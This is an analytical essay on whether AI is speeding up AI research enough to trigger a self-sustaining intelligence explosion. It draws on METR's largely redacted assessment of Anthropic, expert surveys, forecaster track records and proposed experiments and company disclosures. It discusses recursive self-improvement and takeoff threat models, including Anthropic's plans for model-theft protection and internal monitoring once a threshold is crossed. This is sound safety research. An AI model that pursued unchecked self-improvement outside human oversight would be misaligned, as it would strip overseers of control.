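METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris uses this to answer Ord. He says the test scores are just the only part of METR's analysis that Anthropic didn't redact, and weren't the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously.

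Shlegeris is right that the private argument could still hold even if the public one fails. But his reply also means that outsiders can't check the argument that matters. METR admits that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. The public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks is ideal.

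There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose how much Anthropic had removed. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. But METR needs companies to give it access, and it says that criticising redactions could affect that access in future.

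ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This concern is reasonable, and it would apply most strongly to the evidence that would best show what caused the speed-up. Anthropic might be able to publish the size of its speed-up much more safely than the reasons for it.

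### Anthropic's own threshold

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which has two parts. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that the cause is automation by AI rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. By the time it crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development.

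In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

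METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its main assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said the public report understated the acceleration.

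"Less than two" was a poor description of 1.97, though literally true, because nobody can measure this number to within a few tenths. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it is unclear from the scores whether Anthropic is above or below 2.

That same week, Anthropic wrote in the documents for its stock-market flotation that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that in a later filing Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold, judging by both the current pace and what it expected from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications, but not what it would do as a result. The admission makes it harder to argue that METR misread the records, but Anthropic and METR were looking at much the same data, so it doesn't count as a second measurement.

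### Why an early speed-up settles so little

Suppose METR is right about everything. Progress has doubled, and AI is the main reason. The feedback may still sustain itself or fade.

Call the two possibilities S, for sustaining, and F, for fading. If S is true, a clear speed-up by late 2026 is very likely, say with a probability of 0.9. But it is also fairly likely if F is true, because AI would still take over a lot of easy work before running into harder limits. Give it a probability of 0.6. (Both numbers are invented.) Someone who began with even odds should multiply them by the ratio of these probabilities:

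0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5

The odds are now 1.5 to 1 in favour of S, so its probability has risen from 50 to 60 percent. The change is real but much smaller than "twice as fast" suggests.

Doubts about the measurement lower the odds further. If there was a 30 percent chance that the analysis would show a doubling whatever was really happening, perhaps because of a jump like the one Ord describes, the probabilities would become 0.93 and 0.72, and the odds would be only about 1.3 to 1.

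The same observation is much stronger evidence against the view that AI barely helps research. If a doubling had a probability of only 0.1 on that view, METR's result would favour S over it by 9 to 1 and F over it by 6 to 1. People who thought AI's help was trivial should therefore change their minds a lot, while those who already expected a large but temporary boost have seen roughly what they expected.

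METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This finding seems better suited to telling S from F, but a boost could fade over five years without meeting a serious bottleneck in the first year. METR also changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and says it isn't confident in its assessment.

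### Observations that would separate the two

A better test could be based on an argument by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She says AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new speed, because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster.

Suppose that, in the standard model described earlier, r is 1, and efficiency and research effort both used to triple every year. If efficiency now grows twice as fast, it rises ninefold a year, and research effort must also rise ninefold a year to sustain that. New staff and chips still only triple research effort, so AI has to supply another tripling every year. If AI's contribution stops growing, progress falls back towards the old rate.

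Cotra uses similar reasoning to estimate how much AI must already be helping. Part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter about equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. After allowing for the easy ideas that Anthropic has already used up, she guesses that AI makes the company's researchers about ten times as productive. That is double the figure from Redwood Research's formula, which doesn't include this allowance, and close to what staff reported on Slack.

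Even her tenfold figure doesn't show that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Anthropic's models gained about 29 points in a year. If AI's help had grown from nothing to tenfold over those 29 points, each point would have raised researchers' productivity by about 8 percent. Cunningham and colleagues calculated a threshold of about 15 percent per point on their main assumptions, or about 7 percent if efficiency grows tenfold a year. AECI may not match Epoch's scale exactly, and labour is only one part of research effort. So a real doubling, caused mostly by AI, could come from a loop above or below the threshold.

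Seeing the speed-up itself grow would be more informative. Suppose that over the next year Anthropic's rate rises from twice to three times the old rate, while its staff and chips grow no faster than before. If this has a probability of 0.6 under S and 0.15 under F (again invented), seeing it would multiply the odds by four, from 1.5 to 1 to 6 to 1. Not seeing it would lower them to about 0.7 to 1, slightly in favour of fading. Either outcome would shift the odds noticeably, which METR's result so far can't do.

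The two explanations for Anthropic's speed-up also lead to different predictions. If reasoning training caused the speed-up, it should weaken as that training runs out of room to expand. The share of computing power that companies use for reasoning training already seems to be very high, and dprkay doubts that it can double again. If AI's research help is the cause, the pace could hold up after that share stops growing, and each new internal model should make the next one improve measurably faster.

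The clearest natural test would come if the supply of chips grew more slowly while AI kept getting better at research, because outside inputs would then be closer to fixed. If progress still kept speeding up, F would be very hard to defend. So far, Anthropic's chips, staff and AI systems have all grown together, and METR could rule out only a change in how fast one of them grew.

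## Asking experts and forecasters

Most of the estimates so far rely on judgement to fill gaps. Tadepalli chose how much weight to give a doubtful figure, for example, and METR guessed that AI had caused 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration. Researchers can also collect such judgements directly from people who build AI systems or who have good records as forecasters. They ask thousands of people a few short questions in large surveys, and interview a smaller number about their reasons. In some studies, forecasters say what would follow from a particular test result. A few small teams publish dated forecasts and revise them in public.

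### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first results. Respondents rated the chance that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, and each of the five possible answers got between 12 and 26 percent of the responses. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80 percent chance that it would within thirty years.

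*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected answers from 2,778 researchers. Each received only one of three questions about an intelligence explosion, so we can't check whether a person would have answered all three consistently. One question asked about an argument in which AI does nearly all research and development, and within five years the feedback makes technology advance more than ten times as fast.

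Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration is a different question. The argument would be wrong if a software-only takeoff did little for medicine or manufacturing, and right if all technology sped up tenfold, even if the speedup later faded.

Small changes in wording can also move the answers by decades. The combined 2023 forecast gave even odds that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates are hard to reconcile. The date for occupations was also 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted fourteen months before.

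The dates also depend partly on the analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then have to choose what curve to fit to each person's answers and how to combine thousands of curves into one.

### Twenty-five conversations

Interviewers can at least find out how people understand a question. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), having invited 182. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were academics. The interviewers described an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself without people. Then they asked, "Do you expect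 this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?"

Twenty participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only one or two (the paper gives both figures) ruled out recursive self-improvement, but in 16 interviews participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

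Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI would easily come up with ideas but struggle to tell good ones from bad. The agents in the Princeton shadow evaluations later had much the same trouble.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often thought it would need a breakthrough. A former company researcher explained that people inside the companies had seen earlier arguments for slow progress proved wrong. Another participant said academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a third thought they might lose funding.

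Some sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. Believers in fast progress also tend to leave universities for the companies. So a company researcher may expect an explosion because of what she has seen at work, or she may have taken the job because she already expected one. The interviews can't separate these explanations.

The views of 20 people out of 25 also don't reliably show what people across the field think. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through acquaintances and recommendations. They tried to include people who disagreed, but someone who finds the idea silly is less likely to write a paper about it or spend an hour discussing it.

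The definitions also matter, because a participant could reasonably be very worried about AI that meets a strict definition of automating AI research but not about AI that meets only a loose one. The study counted any AI system that could "meaningfully contribute" to the development of leading models. AlphaEvolve arguably qualifies because it slightly reduced Gemini's training time. Forethought's stricter definition, which the study did not adopt, requires AI that can replace any remote research worker at a leading company.

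The most useful question was probably what evidence would change the participants' minds. One doctoral student wanted to see AI propose a new approach to the later stages of training and show that it worked on a fairly large model. A researcher at a big technology company wanted to see models get better at judging research ideas in fields they hadn't trained on. Other people can check whether these things happen more easily than they can check a general feeling that an explosion is likely.

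### If AI matches the best researchers, what follows?

Forecasters can agree on when vastly superhuman AI will arrive and still disagree about nearly everything that matters for takeoff. Suppose two forecasters both expect it in 2035. One thinks that AI will match the best human researchers in 2034 and that everything else will happen within a year. The other thinks that AI will match them in 2027 and that the rest will take eight years because of delays in getting chips and running experiments.

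A conditional question reveals this difference: "If AI matches top researchers on these tests by 2027, what happens next?" The first forecaster would predict a sharp acceleration and the second a mild one. If AI did pass the tests in 2027, we would see over the next couple of years whose prediction was closer.

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study that asked experts and forecasters about the impacts of faster AI R&D. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports the answers of 8 people with experience in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events in general. The institute had already run a much larger study, a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which Hadshar (2023) describes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

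They estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast. To meet this threshold, "effective compute" had to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a company uses twice as much computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

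| Question | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year | over 18% | under 0.5% |

Once both groups assumed that AI could do month-long research projects, most of their disagreement about acceleration disappeared. They had mainly disagreed about whether AI would get that good. But they still disagreed about the extreme events, even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. Superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent these events.

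Even if AI outperformed people on month-long projects, both groups thought a threefold acceleration before 2029 was unlikely, and the experts' estimate barely changed. They put the chance above 50 percent only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters remained doubtful even then. If AI beat people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, it made little difference to either group's estimate, because many of them already expected that to happen by 2027.

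A sample of eighteen people is too small for the exact medians to be reliable. METR also found signs that participants understood the terms differently, and their answers to several questions differed by factors of about a thousand. The question also doesn't distinguish a lasting acceleration from a temporary one. Two years of very fast progress followed by a collapse would count as a "yes", while a self-sustaining acceleration that began in 2029 would count as a "no".

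Conditional forecasts also have the more general weakness that they don't show whether the condition causes the outcome, as Scott Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Suppose forecasters say the economy is likely to be bad if the Democrats win an election. They may think Democrats harm the economy, or they may think a bad economy helps Democrats win. Similarly, AI might match the best researchers in 2027 because companies had bought far more chips than anyone expected, and those chips would speed up progress whether or not AI did any research.

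The Forecasting Research Institute is using a strategy game to test whether AI forecasters can tell cause from coincidence. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with the AI industry.

### A forecast that changed direction

The AI Futures Project is a small group that publishes forecasts and keeps revising them. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In December 2025, the group's new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one, partly because the group expected less help from AI before that point.

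Then the dates started moving closer again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for full automation of coding (the date by which he gives it even odds of happening) from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that little had changed and that the group felt "somewhat more confident".

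Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the assessment implied AI progress was 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

All of the group's authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. The term means AI researchers so good that a company would rather have only them than the world's best human team without AI. Eli Lifland's median was previously about 2030.

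The group can be shown to be wrong only because it publishes probabilities, which most experts never do. When a 4 percent forecast fails, we learn something about the model behind it.

Lifland and colleagues calculated their new dates in several ways. Extrapolating the recent growth in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by AI gives late 2027, and extrapolating people's own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group also took only the runs of its existing model that matched METR's estimate, and the median date in those runs is February 2027.

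The calculations agree fairly well, but they draw on much of the same material, most of it from one company. The February date deserves particular caution because it comes from the small fraction of runs that happened to fit the actual outcome, to which the model had assigned a very low probability. Those runs may have the right assumptions, or the model may be wrong in a way that affects all of its runs. The group looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

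### How past forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared about 18 months of forecasts with what had happened since.

| Who made the forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, in August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, in August 2025 | 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
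| Most forecasters | a three-hour METR time horizon, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024 | a famous unsolved mathematics problem solved by AI in about 2054 | solved in September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public did worst. AI researchers did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if a leader predicted something within six months, people should have expected it within six to eighteen. He had been more bullish than most forecasters, and still missed badly on both of the tests in the table. (He and most others were right that AI wouldn't yet have much effect on employment or economic output.)

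This record suggests that general forecasting skill isn't enough. Superforecasters usually take the outside view, which has predicted AI progress less well than reasoning from one big idea, such as the scaling laws. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one within months. Expertise in AI didn't help much with that question either, since the researchers in Todd's table were off by almost three decades.

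Forecasters haven't always been so far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for most benchmarks were close. They expected AI to score 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7 percent. Their only clear miss was on a test of hacking skills, where they predicted 62 percent and AI reached 82 percent. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged the experts' predictions "just right" overall.

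One group of forecasters correctly expected 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while Todd, who was bullish compared with the rest of his panel, expected only 32 percent a year later. Forecasters can differ this much, so a report of "what forecasters think" should specify which ones.

People are also overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges they were 90 percent confident would contain the answer. On a question about how well AI would do in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall inside more than half of them.

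Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, says he was seriously wrong about 2026. He had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's best guess for Anthropic was well above that, though the top of Greenblatt's range is just within METR's uncertainty range. If Ord is right about the effect of one big training run, Greenblatt may have been less wrong than he thinks. Benchmark forecasts are much easier to score, because anyone can look up the result.

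Alexander reports a disagreement about what to learn from these misses. Progress in mathematics, programming and revenue tends to speed up together, so the many misses may amount to a single mistake, and even good forecasters make some. On that view, there is no particular reason to expect the next forecasts to be too slow. Others think the usual methods don't work for AI and will keep failing. One short period in which nearly everything went faster than expected can't settle this, because anyone who is habitually optimistic would have scored well in it.

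None of these results tests a forecast about takeoff. Someone could have predicted the FrontierMath score exactly by assuming that training runs would keep growing, without any opinion on whether AI can speed up its own development.

Cotra made a related error in her 2020 "biological anchors" forecast, which compared the computing power available for AI with the amount a human brain might need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with getting the role of computing power right, but her central date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. In 2023 Tom Davidson added recursive self-improvement to the calculation, which moved the median only from 2053 to 2043. So a forecaster can understand much of what drives progress and still get the date badly wrong, which is another reason to ask about the steps along the way.

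### Agreement and inside knowledge

Suppose five forecasters each announce that an intelligence explosion is coming, and each is twice as likely to say so if it is than if it isn't. The odds of an explosion should rise by a factor of 32 (2⁵) if they reached their conclusions independently, but only double if all five simply believed the same report.

The revisions of November 2026 look more like the second case. METR's assessment was the largest influence on the AI Futures Project. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people sounding the alarm as a small world and says two of the three it quotes are married to each other. It also quotes a sceptic who thought the redacted report was "missing too much".

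Forecasters and the experts interviewed also share earlier sources. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam observes that several famous takeoff forecasts, including *AI 2027*, use METR's time-horizon data or the same idea. In the 2025 study, interviewers asked participants about *AI 2027*, describing it to those who hadn't read it, just before asking whether they expected an intelligence explosion. Some participants then suggested watching METR's time horizon.

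In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz says the November revisions should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration all along. He also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

His complaint points to the best reason for asking experts, which is that company researchers know things they often can't publish. They use models that nobody outside the company has seen, and they know which experiments failed and whether last month's promising result held up in a larger run. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration before it saw Anthropic's records. Company leaders' forecasts were also the closest in Todd's comparison, despite their interest in sounding optimistic. Outsiders who ignored everything insiders said because of that interest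 would have made worse forecasts.

But insiders know more about how AI is helping research now than about whether the acceleration can sustain itself. That depends on what happens when AI supplies far more research talent than the available chips can support, and no company has been in that position. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, calls this one of the biggest gaps in his own forecast. He says progress could stall for lack of computing power or "go vertical", and he doesn't think anyone else knows which.

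## Experiments and disclosures that could test the assumptions

Ho and Whitfill argue that running experiments is now the best way to make progress on whether AI can speed up its own development. Most work so far has consisted of theory, conceptual argument and statistical analysis of messy data, partly because these methods are cheap and suit the researchers involved. Ho and Whitfill think these methods have already yielded most of what they can from the existing data.

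In the records, staff, chips and training data grew together, but an experimenter can change one and hold the others fixed. Ho and Whitfill don't expect this to end the argument, since people can still put good measurements into a bad model. But few people dispute the need for better data. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and say they need more data to settle the question.

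### Giving teams different amounts of compute

One proposal is to give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover, which would test whether good researchers can make do with few chips. If compute's elasticity is about two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, a team with a quarter of another team's chips should manage about 40 percent of its research effort. A result well above 40 percent would make a software-only takeoff more plausible, and a result near 25 percent would count against it.

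The budgets have to be random because success also affects how much compute people use. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, runs that used more of their computing budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs, even when the agent and the model stayed the same. But an agent whose search is going well may continue for longer, so the correlation doesn't show that a bigger budget would have helped the other runs.

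In a takeoff, research labour would multiply while the stock of chips stayed fixed, so a good experiment would vary labour too. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important. The table shows by what factor research effort would increase if only labour grew.

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the labour | A hundred times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 1 (borderline) | 1.41 | 10 |
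| 2 (substitutes) | 1.46 | 30 |

We would learn very little from doubling the staff, because chance variation could easily hide the difference between a 33 percent gain and a 46 percent one. The cases differ clearly only when labour grows enormously, and nobody can hire a hundred times as many researchers. Even a modest trial, with twenty pairs of researchers each paid $150 an hour for six months, would cost about $6 million, excluding chips.

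### AI agents and managers as substitutes

Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of the human teams, which would be cheaper and would let researchers multiply labour a hundredfold. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for self-improving AI, already provides part of what this experiment needs. In it, an agent pays out of a fixed budget to generate data, train models and evaluate them. When the money runs out, even a training run in progress stops. Experimenters can change the budget while keeping everything else the same.

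A small test of this kind found no benefit from better chips. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight research problems with the coding agent Codex, replacing its A6000 chips with eight much faster H100s. The average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that the agent's poor experiment design was the bottleneck. That seems right for this agent, but one that designed better experiments might gain a lot from faster chips.

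Agents also use chips badly. *ComputeWise* (2026) found that, over 148 runs with simulated chips, agents spent 52 percent of the chip time on work the task needed and 22 percent on unneeded work, and left the chips idle for the other 26 percent. These figures probably overstate the usual waste, because they come from tasks where the waste had persisted. Still, an experiment that gives such an agent more chips partly tests how well it schedules work on them.

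Tests that add more AI labour can mislead in a different way. METR (2026) compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews with two regular contributors that each further 1 percent improvement took people about 16 hours and cost roughly $2,500. It then spent more than $10,000 on agent runs. The older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did, and were cheaper than people at first, but people were more cost-effective by the time spending reached $3,000.

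Extra spending on METR's agents stopped producing gains, perhaps because the agents had used up the kinds of improvement they knew how to find, while people could still find others. A shortage of chips is a less likely explanation, because the agents had constant access to four H100 machines and experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. Repeating the test with several generations of models would help separate the two explanations, because a limit that comes from the agents should move as agents improve.

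Cunningham and colleagues suggest an even easier test, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Comparing the third answer with the product of the first two shows whether the inputs are complements or substitutes. Suppose a manager says that doubling either input alone would make progress 1.3 times as fast, and doubling both would make it twice as fast. Two separate gains of 1.3 multiply to only 1.69, so each input adds more when the other is also doubled, and they are complements. If doubling either alone made progress 1.6 times as fast, and doubling both still made it only twice as fast, the product would be 2.56 and the inputs would be substitutes.

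This survey would cost almost nothing, and researchers can't get the third answer from company budgets. But managers have never worked with a hundred times their present staff. They also compete for staff and chips, which gives them a reason to say they need both.

### Data or algorithms

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much past progress came from better training data. If most of it did, they say, a software-only takeoff might be less likely. People can filter a fixed stock of text only so many times, and new data may cost money or require human work.

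*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compared the effects of newer data and newer model recipes on small models. The experimenters chose one public recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest model size, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while replacing the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Each of the largest runs used about 10^19 calculations, which one H100 chip can do in roughly seven hours, so a small team can afford this kind of work.

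The savings in computing power from the 2025 text and the 2025 recipe clearly overlapped. Independent savings would multiply to about 44-fold, but using both together gave an improvement of 1.57-fold a year, which comes to only about 15-fold. The experimenters still call the two gains mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found the same kind of overlap among changes to the model alone. Combined, the changes made training 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7 times. So if thousands of AI agents each report a small improvement, the total could be much smaller than their reports suggest.

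The result for data may not hold for large models. Small models have little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many changes to recipes were also meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, which a small test can't measure. But data still matters well above this scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites runs by Nvidia, with about 5,000 times as much computing power, in which the choice among three collections of text moved the average score from 53.2 to 60.1. That difference was larger than the gain from the new design studied in the paper.

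People disagree more about what the result means than about the result itself. Ryan Greenblatt points out that many of the historical improvements in data look like things an automated researcher could find by training models on different text and comparing their scores. If so, AI could speed up this kind of progress a lot. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) also argues that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but not stop it. The experiment can't settle the disagreement, because it measured how much the improvements in data had helped, not how hard they were to find. Researchers could test that by giving AI agents the 2019 text and measuring how quickly they rediscover the better ways of filtering it.

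### Do small experiments predict large ones?

A software-only takeoff would be much easier if researchers could test ideas on small models and trust the results. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that the biggest gains grow with scale, largely by comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

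A revised version of the paper halves its estimate of the total gain to about 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and amount of data contributes another factor of 3.7. Together, these two scale-dependent gains make up 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* takes this seriously but warns that the largest runs used about 10^18 calculations, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. One run of 10^23 calculations would cost about $170,000, assuming that an H100 costs $2.50 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its capacity, so repeating the work at that size wouldn't be prohibitively expensive. On the same assumptions, a frontier run of 10^27 calculations would cost about $1.7 billion, and only a few companies could afford even one.

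A gain that grows with scale can still be easy to find at small scale. The Transformer already beat the LSTM easily in the small runs, so a researcher with one chip could have picked the winner. The value of small tests depends on how often they pick the wrong one. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Small tests also miss some algorithms that work only at large scale. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure whether many small experiments could replace large ones.

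The second mistake, rejecting an idea that fails on a small model but would work on a large one, is worse for a takeoff on a fixed supply of chips. The idea never gets a large training run, whereas pursuing an idea that works only on small models wastes one such run. Training models to reason may be an idea that small tests would have wrongly ruled out, since it would probably have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2.

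Researchers could test this by trying fifty ideas on small models, writing down how much each should help at a hundred times the scale, and then running all fifty at that scale, including the ones that seemed to fail on small models. The case for a compute bottleneck would be weaker if the predictions were accurate, and stronger if they got steadily worse as the gap in scale grew. AI companies may be able to answer part of the question without new experiments, because they already know which of their ideas still helped in larger tests.

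### What companies could publish

Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires evidence from inside companies. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they would most like to have, and the main ones are below.

| What a company could publish | What it would help to pin down | What researchers have now |
|---|---|---|
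| Training compute for models since 2024 | growth in algorithmic efficiency | uncertain outside estimates |
| Staff numbers, split into researchers and engineers and by seniority | growth in human research labour | total headcount |
| Spending on experiments, by research area and year | how far experiments limit automated research | rough shares of compute for a few companies |
| Spending on running AI as a researcher | how much AI labour counts in total research effort | no data |
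| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | growth in research effort, by a second route | partial figures from public filings |
| Share of technical advances made by AI | how much research effort rises as AI gets more capable | surveys and counts of code |
| Efficiency gains at several sizes of training run | whether better algorithms raise capability as much as extra training compute | an assumption that they do |
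| Spending on data | how much of the progress data explains | almost nothing |

The price index affects the estimate of r because chips get cheaper while wages don't. Suppose a company's research spending quadruples in a year while the average price of its inputs falls by a quarter. It has then bought 5.3 times as much research. If algorithmic efficiency tripled over the same year, and both kept growing at those rates, r would be 0.66, instead of the 0.79 calculated from spending alone.

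The effect of capability on research effort is the hardest of these to measure. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of how extra capability affects productivity. Most trials compare AI with no AI, but this one could compare a new model with an older one. Suppose the newer model scored five points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If each point raised research effort by 15 percent, their threshold for a loop, effort would roughly double. At the 9 percent they calculated from past models, it would rise by about 54 percent. A reasonably big trial could detect that difference. Fewer people might refuse to take part than in METR's trials, because everyone would have some AI to use. But the trial would measure only the effect on people's work, so researchers would still need to know how much of total research effort that work supplies.

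METR staff who worked on the paper say that companies have released a lot of useful data in the past six months and could release much more. Governments mostly don't require them to. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting rules either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which figures to report. They suggest that companies report standard figures to governments and outside auditors, including how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

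### Naming the evidence in advance

New evidence won't help much if people decide what it means after seeing it. For example, people who expect a takeoff can read a finding that data plays a large role in AI progress as good news for automated researchers, while doubters can see a bottleneck. The blog post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* is an attempt to prevent this. It lists observations in advance and grades how much each should count. The table gives some of these observations, with another possible explanation for each.

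| Observation | Grade | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after chip supplies approach their limits | strong | people made a breakthrough |
| A good randomised trial shows that research labour brings compounding gains | strong | the result holds only at small scale |
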